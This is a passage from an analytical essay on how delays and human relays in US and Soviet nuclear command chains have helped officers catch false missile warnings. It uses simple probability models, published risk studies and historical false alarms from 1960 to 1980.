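# Delay and human relay in nuclear command chains as an unplanned safety margin

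## The chain from sensor to launch crew

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that carry warnings of an attack to a national leader and the leader's orders to nuclear forces. Some of those people pass messages on, some check them, and some wait, all of which takes time. How often has this delay let someone find an error before it caused a launch, and is automation now removing the delay without anyone having decided to?

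The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress, repeats an estimate that the American network contains 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe a patchwork that grew over decades as separate military communities each added what they needed. This is one reason to expect unplanned delays in it.

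Official documents define NC3 by its functions. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, lists five, which Hays (2026) reproduces in *On the Precipice*: detecting and characterizing an attack; adapting nuclear plans to events; setting up a conference between the president and advisers; receiving and executing the president's orders; and managing and directing the forces. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, uses another official list of five, which also covers the everyday training and upkeep of the forces. Harvey (2019), a former Pentagon official, gives only four in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, in the order they would occur in a crisis: detect the attack, confer, send the decision, and keep control of the surviving forces.

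The chain must satisfy a rule that its operators call "always/never." Weapons must always launch when the president orders it, and they must never launch or detonate without that order. The rule does not protect against a valid order that a president gives because of a false warning. In *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle (2025) rates the safeguards against accidental or unauthorized launch as strong, but writes that preventing a launch based on a miscalculation depends on people and their behavior.

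### The warning relay

The chain has two halves. The warning relay carries sensor data, and judgments about the data, up to the president, and the order relay carries the president's decision down to the launch crews.

A warning begins when infrared satellites detect the heat of a large rocket's exhaust plume soon after launch. The satellites send the data to ground stations, which process it and pass the result to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado; US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Knight-Boyle describes these transfers as immediate, so a person has little chance to delay the warning at this stage.

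Radars at five sites, in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, later track the missile in mid-flight and estimate where it will land. The official term for this pairing of satellite and radar is "dual phenomenology." The two sources are independent and work on different physical principles, so whatever causes a false reading in an infrared sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar.

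Human judgment enters at the warning centers. Teams at NORAD and STRATCOM review the processed data and tell their commanders how confident they are that a missile attack is under way. Whether this assessment goes further up the chain depends on more than the sensor data. According to Knight-Boyle, the president would probably be told if confidence were high enough, if other intelligence supported the assessment, and especially if the United States were already in a crisis.

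The assessment then goes to a conference call. General Robert Kehler, a former commander of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that the process works from the bottom up: advisers try to confirm the warning against available intelligence, more senior people join, and the president joins if the matter still looks serious. Hays describes a scripted sequence of threat conferences, missile attack conferences, and execution conferences. To bring in the president, the command center calls the White House Military Office, which finds and connects him. In an apparent massive surprise attack, however, the STRATCOM commander or the officer in charge of the Pentagon center would probably add the president at once, leaving fewer people to catch an error.

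The president receives a briefing on the attack and a short list of prepared strikes. Without needing anyone else's agreement, the president can pick one, ask planners for a new option, or wait to see whether anything lands.

### The order relay

The path down from the president is shorter. The president uses a code on a card, the "biscuit," to prove his identity to a command center, normally the one in the Pentagon. Staff there turn his order into an emergency action message (EAM), the short coded message that carries an authenticated order to US nuclear forces, and transmit it over several radio and satellite links at once. If an attack destroys the fixed command posts, crews aboard two types of aircraft, the E-4B and the E-6B, can take over. Published accounts disagree even on simple points. Cortino and Murphy write that one E-4B is always in the air, while Knight-Boyle writes that one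 is always ready to take off within minutes.

The message finally reaches the crews of submarines, bombers and silo-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The ICBM crews compare the codes in the message with codes on a sealed card and, if they match, prepare to launch. Five two-officer crews together control a squadron of 50 ICBMs, and "votes" from two crews are enough to launch them, so the missiles could still be launched if three crews hesitated. Bombers can turn back, but nobody can recall or disarm a ballistic missile in flight.

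Staff in the warning relay can question whether a warning is true, while staff in the order relay can question only whether an order is genuine. An order from a president misled by a false alarm would still be genuine, so the order relay's check would not stop it.

The Soviet Union built a similar chain, which Russia inherited. Satellites and radars report to a warning center, the center reports to the General Staff, and a communications briefcase, the Cheget, connects the leader to the command posts. The defense minister and the chief of the General Staff also have such briefcases, so the leader less clearly holds sole authority than an American president does. Russia also reportedly keeps a system, which Western writers call "Dead Hand," for retaliating after an attack has killed the leadership. Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, calls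 it automated, but David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes duty officers in a bunker who would still have to act. Much less is public about how long people in the Russian chain take at each step, and the similar layout gives little indication of that.

### How many minutes there are

The best-known estimate is that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Readers often take this figure as official because it appears in a second primer by the Congressional Research Service, but the primer attributes it to "some analysts." The other timings are similarly unofficial.

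| Step | Published figure | Source and standing |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of an ICBM attack | 15–30 minutes; about 30 from Russia | Hays, an analyst; Harvey, a former official |
| Warning of an attack from a submarine | Minutes; almost none if it is close to the coast | Hays; Harvey |
| Radar confirmation | About 10 minutes after launch; 10–20 minutes | Knight-Boyle, from advocacy groups' figures; Harvey |
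| President's decision | Less than 10 minutes | Analysts, as the Congressional Research Service reports |
| Sending the order | About 1 minute | Knight-Boyle, an analyst |
| ICBMs leave their silos | As little as 2 minutes after the crews receive the order | Knight-Boyle, from a 2019 timeline by Bruce Blair, a former launch officer |
| Submarine missiles ready | About 15 minutes after the order | Knight-Boyle |

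The flight time of about half an hour follows from distance and speed, and nobody seriously disputes it. Official documents confirm the parts of the chain and the use of two physical sources. Estimates of how many minutes each step in the chain takes are reconstructions, some of them by people who once worked in it. Winnefeld, a retired admiral who commanded NORAD, says only that there may be "a matter of minutes to get everything done." Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide.

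The ten-minute estimate comes from rough subtraction. If the missile's flight takes 30 minutes and sending and executing the order takes three, 27 minutes are left. If radar confirms the attack ten minutes after launch, 17 remain; if it takes 20, seven remain. The assessment, the search for the president, the briefing and the proof of identity must all fit into that time. Radar confirmation, as the second-source check, is the chain's main protection against a faulty sensor, but it is also one of the longest steps. Knight-Boyle notes that a president under such pressure might decide to launch before any radar data arrived.

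### Why the minutes matter

The time pressure on the president comes from the option of launch under attack, launching missiles after sensors detect an attack and before it destroys them. (Hays uses the phrase only for a launch after the first detonations and calls the earlier choice launch on tactical warning; Harvey and Winnefeld use it in the wider sense.) ICBMs stand in silos whose locations an enemy knows, so a president who waits may lose most of them. But once launched, the missiles cannot be recalled.

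American planners wanted the option to launch on warning because they believed deterrence required being able to retaliate even against a massive attack with little warning. Harvey still sees value in it, since an enemy planning to strike the silos could not count on the missiles still being there. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, argue that the policy pushes the president toward launching. Defenders of the present posture answer, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, that US forces can survive a first strike and that nothing obliges a president to launch on a warning. Both claims can be true, because a president may be free to wait and still feel pressed to launch by a briefing that begins with the number of minutes left.

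Submarines are mainly what make waiting possible. An enemy cannot reliably find them at sea, so the 15 minutes their crews need to prepare a launch matter little, and the president can ride out an attack and still answer it. Harvey adds that ICBMs are much less attractive targets now that each carries one warhead, rather than the three or ten they typically carried in the Cold War. On such grounds, President Obama directed the Pentagon in his 2013 guidance to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its plans, while keeping the option.

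Surviving missiles are useless, though, without someone to order their launch. Harvey thinks the hardest Cold War case was a cruise missile launched from a submarine near the east coast, which could hit Washington with almost no warning before an attack on the silos. Winnefeld says that if the president dies before acting, it will be very difficult to get a usable decision from a successor. Leaders therefore have a reason to hurry if the command system might not survive, whether or not the missiles would.

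Winnefeld proposes to loosen this with "decide under attack," which would let the president order a response that would begin only after a few hours, using submarines, bombers that had taken off and any surviving ICBMs. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but it would stand if a real attack killed him. Winnefeld concedes that this could go wrong in one way, if the president gave a delayed order on a false warning and then either he was lost with no successor at hand or the whole command system was lost. Having watched many exercises, he considers the odds of this minuscule compared with the likelihood that a president will be unsure in the vital minutes. Under his scheme, however, an order given in error would lead to a launch unless somebody acted to stop it.

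### Planned and unplanned delay

Winnefeld's few hours would be a delay deliberately built into the procedure. The existing chain has smaller ones. The two-person rule requires two authorized people to confirm and act. Split knowledge means that no single person has enough information to complete a critical step. Authentication makes a crew stop and compare codes. Many weapons also carry permissive action links, electronic locks that open only to the right code. Hays writes that their designers meant them to slow the process and leave room for a last human check, but this may overstate the case. He says their function is to keep unauthorized people from arming a weapon, and he notes that unclassified details of the modern locks are not available, so the delay could as easily be a side effect as a goal.

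Planners can count these delays. The two minutes for ICBMs, for instance, already include the time in which crews check the order.

No such count includes unplanned delay. It arises when one officer has to reach another by telephone, when a clerk retypes a message from one machine into another, or when somebody does not believe what a screen shows. Winnefeld mentions advisers who "may be hard to find." The length of the delay depends on the hour and the person, so nobody can rely on it for safety. It can also be removed without anyone having to argue for its removal. Abolishing the two-person rule would require someone to sign a rule change, but an engineer could replace a telephone call with a data link as a routine improvement to communications.

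Some delay is only partly planned, because officers expect to ask questions but no timetable allows time for them. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning and asked for a nuclear strike, the officer who took the call should not refuse but should say that he needed more information. Peter Feaver, a political scientist, told the Senate in 2017 that such questions would slow the process down. Both men were describing a president who calls for a strike when no missiles are on the way. If the military calls the president to warn of an attack, the same questions have to fit into the ten minutes.

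## How delay can stop an error, and when it cannot

When a false warning arrives, one group of people checks whether it is true while another passes it on, briefs the president and prepares for an order. The error does no harm if the checkers find it before the chain reaches its point of commitment, after which correcting the error can no longer stop the launch. The safety margin is the time left before that point when they find the error.

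### The race in numbers

Suppose that checking starts as soon as the false warning appears, and that the checkers are equally likely to find the error in any given minute, however long they have already been looking. Correction times then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution. If a correction takes m minutes on average, the chance that the error is still uncorrected after t minutes is

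e^(−t/m)

where e is about 2.718. With an average of four minutes, 37% of errors survive the first four minutes, 14% survive eight and 5% survive twelve.

Some errors will never come to light through waiting. Everyone may be looking at the same faulty data, or the cause may lie where nobody thinks to look. If these make up a share q of all errors, the chance becomes

q + (1 − q)e^(−t/m)

which stays above q however long the president waits.

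The two cases below use invented numbers for illustration. Both set m to four minutes and q to zero, and assume that nobody can stop an order once the president has sent it.

In one case, the president decides as soon as advisers have briefed him. With a slow warning relay, the briefing ends at minute 14, when 3% of false warnings are still uncorrected. Replacing some telephone calls with a data link ends the briefing at minute 10, when 8% are still uncorrected. The president is then more likely to base his decision on a false warning, even though the checkers work as well as before.

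In the other case, the president waits as long as he can. The missiles must leave by minute 25, and sending and carrying out the order takes eight minutes, so he must decide by minute 17. At that point, 1.4% of false warnings are still uncorrected. If engineers cut the eight minutes to three, he can wait until minute 22, and the share still uncorrected falls to 0.4%.

| Change | President who decides once briefed | President who waits until the last moment |
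|---|---|---|
| Warning relay four minutes faster | Chance rises from 3% to 8% | No change, unless checking also starts earlier |
| Order relay five minutes faster | No change | Chance falls from 1.4% to 0.4% |

The effect of automation depends on whether it speeds up the warning relay or the order relay, and on how the president behaves. A president who feels pressed to answer at once loses time when the warning relay gets faster, and gains nothing from a faster order relay because he doesn't use the extra minutes.

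### If someone can cancel the order

Crews who have received an order but not yet carried it out could still stop if someone told them in time. Suppose a cancellation reaches the crews instantly and works until the missiles leave. If the president decides at minute 10 and the order relay takes eight minutes, the missiles leave at minute 18. The checkers then have until minute 18 instead of minute 10 to catch the error, and the chance of a mistaken launch falls from 8% to about 1%. If engineers cut the relay to three minutes, the missiles leave at minute 13 and the chance rises to about 4%. The slow relay provides this safety margin only if someone can cancel the order.

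If the president waits, the missiles launch at minute 25 with either relay. The chance is 0.2% in both cases, so the faster order relay no longer helps him.

It is generous to assume that a cancellation arrives instantly. If it took the full eight minutes, it would have to be sent at the same moment as the order to arrive in time, so the delay would not help. The hours of delay that Winnefeld proposes would give a cancellation ample time to arrive. If errors take four minutes on average to correct, almost the only ones left after two hours would be the share q that waiting cannot expose.

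### Which delays are worth having

Delay helps only while someone is checking. If the message would have spent the four minutes that the data link saved in a queue, unseen by anyone able to check it, losing those minutes takes away no checking time. A faster relay can even add to the checking time. Suppose the only people who can find the error learn of the warning at minute 5, and the president must decide by minute 17. They have 12 minutes to check, and 5% of errors get past them. If the warning reaches them at minute 1, they have 16 minutes, and under 2% of errors get past them.

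Faster checking can also outweigh a shorter wait, because the formula depends only on the ratio of t to m. The president who now decides at minute 10 instead of 14 faces no greater risk if the average correction time falls from four minutes to about 2.9. If it falls to two minutes, the chance of an uncorrected error is 0.7%, compared with 3% originally. A data link that brought radar readings to someone who could interpret them might therefore reduce the risk even though it shortened the wait, but one that only sent the same unexamined warning up the chain faster would increase it.

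The case for waiting is weaker if no amount of waiting would expose some errors. If the share of such errors, q, is 5%, the five extra minutes from a faster order relay lower the chance only from 6.4% to 5.4% for the president who waits. At minute 14, nearly two-thirds of the errors still uncorrected are of this kind. An alarm that has lasted that long also looks more like a real attack. More time with the same data will not help much here, but checking a second source might, since it can expose an error shared by everyone watching the original sensor.

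A president who waits long enough may learn that a warning was false because the predicted impact does not come. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, calls slow decision-making a possible "blessing in disguise". If the warning system predicts an impact in 10 minutes and officials are still conferring after 15 with no impact, there was probably no launch. A president who intends to launch before the missiles land cannot use this test.

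The exponential curve probably overstates the benefit of long waits. Checkers are likely to find the easy errors early, so the errors that remain after ten minutes are harder to find than average, and checkers catch fewer of them in each later minute than the formula predicts. Public data on how long real corrections took are too sparse to establish the curve's shape.

The formula also includes only one of the two mistakes Marsh describes, which are failing to answer a real attack and launching when there is none. For a given quality of warning, a rule that makes one less likely makes the other more likely. Better checking can reduce both, so a commander who would never agree to wait longer might still welcome a quicker way to contact a radar site.

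### Published models

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modeled the events that would follow an alarm during a US-Soviet crisis. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from an attack unless their countries adopted launch on warning. In these studies, this means acting on one kind of sensor, whereas launch under attack means waiting until satellites and radar both indicate an attack. Using NORAD's records of false alarms, they estimated that a lengthy crisis with launch on warning in force would carry about a 50% chance of an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack, though a leader could still decide not to act on it.

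NORAD used three levels of conference call to judge a warning. A missile display conference brought duty officers together to look at a possible threat. A threat assessment conference followed if the threat looked more serious, and a missile attack conference brought in the president. According to figures NORAD gave Marsh, the number of missile display conferences rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. There were six threat assessment conferences in those seven years, two each in 1978, 1979 and 1980. The United States is not known to have held a missile attack conference.

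Marsh criticized a 1984 forerunner of this model, by Sennott and Crissey, for treating every missile display conference as a false alarm. She argued that the number of conferences had grown partly because sensors had become more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the rules for calling one. Her more damaging objection was that Sennott and Crissey had made retaliation automatic once an alarm outlasted the deadline, which left out the people who would decide whether to launch.

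Her own model deals mostly with the second-source check and very little with time. She counted only threat assessment conferences as serious false alarms and took their rate as one a year. With launch on warning, a president could therefore face a false alarm backed by a single kind of sensor about once a year. With launch under attack, the satellites and the radars would both have to give false alarms, and the two would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the time she allowed for carrying out a launch order. If a missile's flight takes 30 minutes, the second false alarm must start within 27 minutes of the first. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of this is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, so it would happen on average once in 19,467 years.

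For submarine missiles, with a window of nine minutes, the calculation gives 58,400 years. A shorter window makes the president safer in this calculation because the only effect of more time is a greater chance that a second sensor fails. Marsh describes people correcting alarms throughout her thesis, but she leaves them out of this calculation.

The weak point is the assumption that the two kinds of sensor give false alarms independently. A research rocket that resembles a missile would show up on both. A fault in a computer that handles data from both could produce two false displays at once, although a call to the sensor sites should expose it. Marsh assumes peacetime and acknowledges that sabotage would make the odds worse.

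*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) includes crises in its model and quotes Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD weighed evidence. In his account, NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. In a severe crisis the intelligence would already point toward war, so a single faulty sensor could supply the second sign. NORAD also considered treating an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack. If Blair is right, the second-source check is weakest during a crisis, when a mistake is most likely to lead to a launch.

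Barrett and colleagues therefore let an alarm reach the leader during a crisis if nobody has resolved it by the deadline. They assume that he waits until then, like the patient president in the example above. They also assume exponential correction times, with an average somewhere between one and six minutes and most likely 3.5. Their decision times come from Wallace and colleagues. Putting the most likely values into their formula gives the share of alarms that would outlast the deadline under launch on warning:

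| Apparent attack | Most likely decision time | Alarms still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs aimed at the United States | 20.25 minutes | 0.3% |
| ICBMs aimed at Russia | 16 minutes | 1% |
| Submarine missiles aimed at the United States | 3.25 minutes | 40% |
| Submarine missiles aimed at Russia | Close to zero | Close to 100% |

Checkers who need a few minutes will nearly always meet a deadline of 16 or 20 minutes, but they will often miss one of three minutes and always fail when they have no time at all. Most of the danger in this part of the model therefore comes from alarms about submarines, where automating a relay could gain or lose only a minute or two. The ICBM figures also depend heavily on the decision time. *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*, a brief from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives a US president "at most twelve minutes". If this were all the time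 available for checking, about 3% of ICBM alarms would still be unresolved when it ran out, ten times the share in the table.

To estimate the yearly risk of war from unresolved alarms, Barrett and colleagues needed to know how often crises occur and how leaders respond to false warnings. They set the most likely rate at one crisis in 50 years, each lasting between 13 and 30 days. They had no past cases of a leader receiving a false warning during a crisis, so they treated every probability of a launch from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Their only case from a calm period was the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, when Russia's leadership considered a response but did not launch. Their method gives an average launch probability of one in three from that single case.

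Barrett and colleagues estimate a median probability of 0.9% a year that the United States or Russia launches on a false warning, with a mean of 2% and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%. Barrett and colleagues also modeled keeping submarines far enough from the other country's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as ICBMs. The median fell to 0.5% if one country did this and to 0.3% if both did. This is the best support in the published models for the idea that extra minutes reduce risk, but the result follows almost directly from the assumptions, because the model lengthens only the deadline and holds the alarm rate and correction times fixed.

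About half of Barrett and colleagues' main estimate comes from calm periods, when a threat assessment conference in the model has some probability of going on to the president that does not depend on timing. That probability is based on how many such conferences have so far ended without going further. Barrett and colleagues point out that, as a result, a lower rate of false alarms raises the estimated chance that the next conference reaches the president, because there are fewer harmless conferences in the record. This cancels part of the benefit of having fewer alarms.

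They list other weaknesses. The alarm counts were 30 years old when they used them, because NORAD had stopped publishing such figures in the mid-1980s. They assumed that the Russian system works like the American one. They had little data to test the exponential curve, which also assumes that waiting can expose every error. The absence of such a war in 37 years could rule out only models with a best estimate above 8% a year, which is a very weak test. They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular numbers. Hellman, whose work supplied their crisis rate, says in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that methods from nuclear power and spaceflight face significant challenges when analysts apply them to deterrence. The output of such models is too uncertain to show whether a few minutes more or less in the relay has changed the risk of war. The models are more useful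 for showing where minutes would matter, which is wherever the deadline is about as long as a check takes.

### Slack and added safeguards

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered an explanation, missing from these models, of why some systems have minutes to spare and others do not. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and other hazardous technologies, he classified systems by two properties. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last in a fixed order, and operators have little slack, meaning spare time, people or equipment. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident however careful its operators are, because it will fail in ways they did not expect and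 leave them too little time to recover. He called such accidents "normal".

He also noted that designers must build buffers into a tightly coupled system beforehand, while people in a loosely coupled one can often improvise them with whatever is at hand. An officer who uses the delay from a slow relay to telephone a radar site is improvising. Replacing the relay with a data link tightens the coupling. (Separate theories of drift cover how organizations gradually give up slack.) In terms of the race, tight coupling shortens t, while complexity lengthens m and increases q.

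High-reliability theory is the main reply to Perrow. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which ran complex and tightly coupled operations for years with very few serious accidents. They attributed this to leaders who made safety a priority, backups for people and equipment, constant training, and a culture in which the person nearest a problem could act on it. If they are right, good organization can make up for having little slack.

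In the lecture slides *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, Hayes (2018) describes how each school would view the American nuclear system at the end of the Cold War. The high-reliability school would see committed leaders, backup sensors and well-trained crews, in a system loose enough for people to react to near misses and recover. Perrow's followers would see rapid warning, decision and launch, linked across the world and hidden from outside scrutiny. The absence of an accidental nuclear war fits either view, and the disagreement is partly a matter of temperament. But the schools also disagree about whether people had time to recover, which is a factual question. Records of how long corrections took, compared with the time available, are direct evidence on it.

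The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear operations in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow's. He argued that an added safeguard is another component that can fail, interact with the rest of the system, or make it harder for operators to understand what is happening. It can also make people confident enough to run the system faster or closer to its limits, which uses up the margin the safeguard provided.

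Hayes summarizes two of Sagan's examples from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A bear climbing a fence set off a perimeter alarm at one base, which led to a false alarm at another, where nuclear-armed interceptors prepared to take off. A few days later, operators of an emergency radar network set up to watch for missiles from Cuba reported one heading for Florida. A software test simulating a launch had coincided with a satellite appearing on the screen. The radars that should have provided a check were not working, and nobody had told the operators to expect the satellite. Waiting exposed the error, because the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion.

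Adding sensors to a warning system can also slow down the checking they were supposed to help. Hayes reports a 1987 analysis of this problem by Ashton Carter, later defense secretary. Carter thought it very unlikely that independent sensors would all give a false warning on the same day, though sensors with a common flaw might. He worried more about partial failures, which would leave officers to interpret a mixture of true and false readings. Conflicting data were normal in the warning system, he wrote, because the sensors were not precise enough to agree. Another sensor may therefore catch an error that the existing ones share but lengthen the average time needed to reach a judgment. Carter concluded that too many sensors could increase the risk of both missing a real attack and launching on a false one. He also concluded that reducing outages and describing an attack more accurately would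 help avoid both mistakes.

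## How missile warnings were relayed and checked

Published records describe at least a dozen American false alarms between 1960 and 1980 in enough detail to examine how each was found to be false. In the early 1960s, officers at NORAD checked an alarm mostly by talking to other people and looking for further signs of war. NORAD began linking its warning systems into a computer network in 1972, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a set of declassified documents with commentary from the National Security Archive. By 1979, its computers were sending warnings to several command posts at once, without a person approving each transmission.

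### Alarms checked mostly by voice

In October 1960, a new radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the moon, which generated a report of a missile attack. The National Security Archive notes that officers quickly understood the report was false. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) recounts that one of them asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. He was in New York, which was evidence from outside the warning system that a Soviet attack on the United States was unlikely.

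The next alarm, in November 1961, came from a communications failure rather than a false reading. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, lost its lines to Thule and to NORAD at the same moment. A fault could have explained the loss of one line, but losing both looked like the start of an attack, so SAC ordered its bomber crews to get ready for take-off. Schlosser writes that a B-52 flying near Thule then reported the base intact. The lines were supposed to be separate, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, which had failed.

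The false report of a missile heading for Florida during the Cuban missile crisis, described above, came from a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey. It is the only one of these four early alarms that was shown to be false by waiting.

In May 1967, a burst of radio noise from the sun disturbed all three radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), in Greenland, Alaska and England. It looked like deliberate jamming, which commanders could have taken for the start of an attack. Delores Knipp and colleagues reconstructed the episode in the journal *Space Weather* in 2016. They credit the Air Force's solar forecasters, who told commanders that the sun was the cause. Comparing the radars with one another would not have helped, because the noise affected all three.

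### The network in 1979 and 1980

The records are much better for 1979 and 1980 because the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes four main command posts: NORAD, SAC in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate center at Fort Ritchie, Maryland.

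The infrared satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles off the coasts, sent their data directly to all four posts. The other sensors, including BMEWS, reported only to NORAD, which analyzed their data and sent the results to the other three. A duty officer at SAC could therefore check NORAD's account of a submarine attack against the sensor data, but he had only NORAD's analysis of a BMEWS reading.

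Any sign of a threat, or even ambiguous data, led the posts to hold the first of the three levels of conference call, the missile display conference. Hart and Goldwater counted them:

| Period | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on a possible threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 |

The routine conferences averaged nearly seven a day. Each followed either a physical event that a sensor detected or a change in the sensors' setup. The much smaller numbers that NORAD later gave Marsh must cover only the conferences on possible threats.

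False data from a computer or communications device was a separate problem. NORAD officials told the investigators that it might happen two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of it before June 1980. The statistics are therefore poorest for this kind of error, which automatic distribution can spread.

Four alarms in those 18 months each led to a threat assessment conference, where senior officers could order steps to protect the forces. They occurred on October 3 and November 9, 1979, and on March 15 and June 3, 1980. Sensors tracking real objects caused the October and March conferences, and data-handling faults at NORAD caused the other two. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, the level that included the president.

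### A falling rocket and a training launch

At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon center telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In a memo to Brzezinski that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes."

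Odom believed that the rules required the Pentagon duty officer to start a higher-level call, which would have added Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer considered the call but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the expected time of impact was passing. If Odom was right about the rules, the officer had to depart from procedure to take those facts into account.

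Odom took some comfort in knowing that the White House switchboard could have connected Brzezinski and President Carter instantly. But he recognized that their data would have been too uncertain for anyone to make a confident decision. A faster relay would have given the president more time with the report but no new way to check it.

Two days later, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that the cause was still unknown. There was no sign of a malfunction, and a decaying Soviet space object was starting to look less likely as the cause. A year later, Hart and Goldwater nevertheless attributed the alarm to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. A few weeks before the October alarm, another radar had tracked a decaying object, also with "high confidence," and Odom remarked that this report had been accurate. That radar had worked properly and tracked something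 harmless, so confidence in a sensor is poor evidence of an attack.

The March alarm began when Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of their training. Such launches were not unusual, but the "fan" of one missile's track, the area where it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the conference began at 9:32 p.m. in Washington and ended five minutes later, once officers had placed the impacts in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The officers had needed more evidence to do this, and time for it to arrive.

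By then the alert had reached some of the forces. SAC had changed its readiness at 9:30, and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war, had started rolling at 9:32. Odom thought the duty officers might have avoided the conference, though he considered it prudent from what he heard on the line.

### Simulated missiles on real displays

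On November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. NORAD's system automatically sent such warnings to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the simulated attack soon appeared on screens at SAC and the Pentagon. Brzezinski also received a telephone call about it.

The main official account is a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, which Odom prepared for Brzezinski to pass on (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Brown wrote that the NORAD staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they followed the procedures for a mass raid. The duty officer in the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. According to the National Security Archive, ten fighters and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post also took off, the latter without the president or the defense secretary on board.

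In less than a minute, officers at SAC and in the Pentagon noticed details that could not have been present in a real attack. NORAD began to find inconsistencies after about a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no submarine-launched missiles, although the display showed more than 200 on their way. The conference ruled that the attack was not real less than six minutes after the first alarm.

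Brown attributed the early doubts to "direct paths of critical warning information from sensors to users." So automatic distribution had spread both the alarm and the means of checking it. SAC officers could look at a second display in 1979, whereas in 1961 SAC had needed a bomber crew to tell it whether Thule still existed.

Accounts disagree about how far the alert went. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), a news agency commentary, describes bomber and missile forces as being on "full alert." Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any US nuclear forces. He had reason to reassure the president, but he was reporting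 less than two weeks after the event on orders his own department could trace. His account deserves more weight than later retellings, though it is not conclusive.

NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live display. Early press reports blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion. After four months of investigation, Hartinger (1980), the general who commanded NORAD, reported to the Air Force chief of staff that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. He could not say whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received one because of a "lack of funds."

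The Pentagon then banned connecting the test computer to the main system unless everyone concerned had been notified. Test data soon got through again, twice in two days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On March 5, a computer at a West Coast radar site that was not yet in service mistook a simulated target for a real one. NORAD held a missile display conference within about a minute and rejected the report.

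On March 6, a ground station in Australia transmitted satellite test data as real because somebody had set a switch wrongly. The Joint Chiefs' staff blamed the operator in Australia, while William Perry, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, blamed an operator in Colorado who had given the wrong instruction. This time, all users had known about the test for 72 hours, lights at NORAD marked it as a test, and a voice line connected everyone involved. They recognized the error immediately. NORAD held its conference four minutes after the order to throw the switch, and no forces reacted.

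### Six minutes or eight

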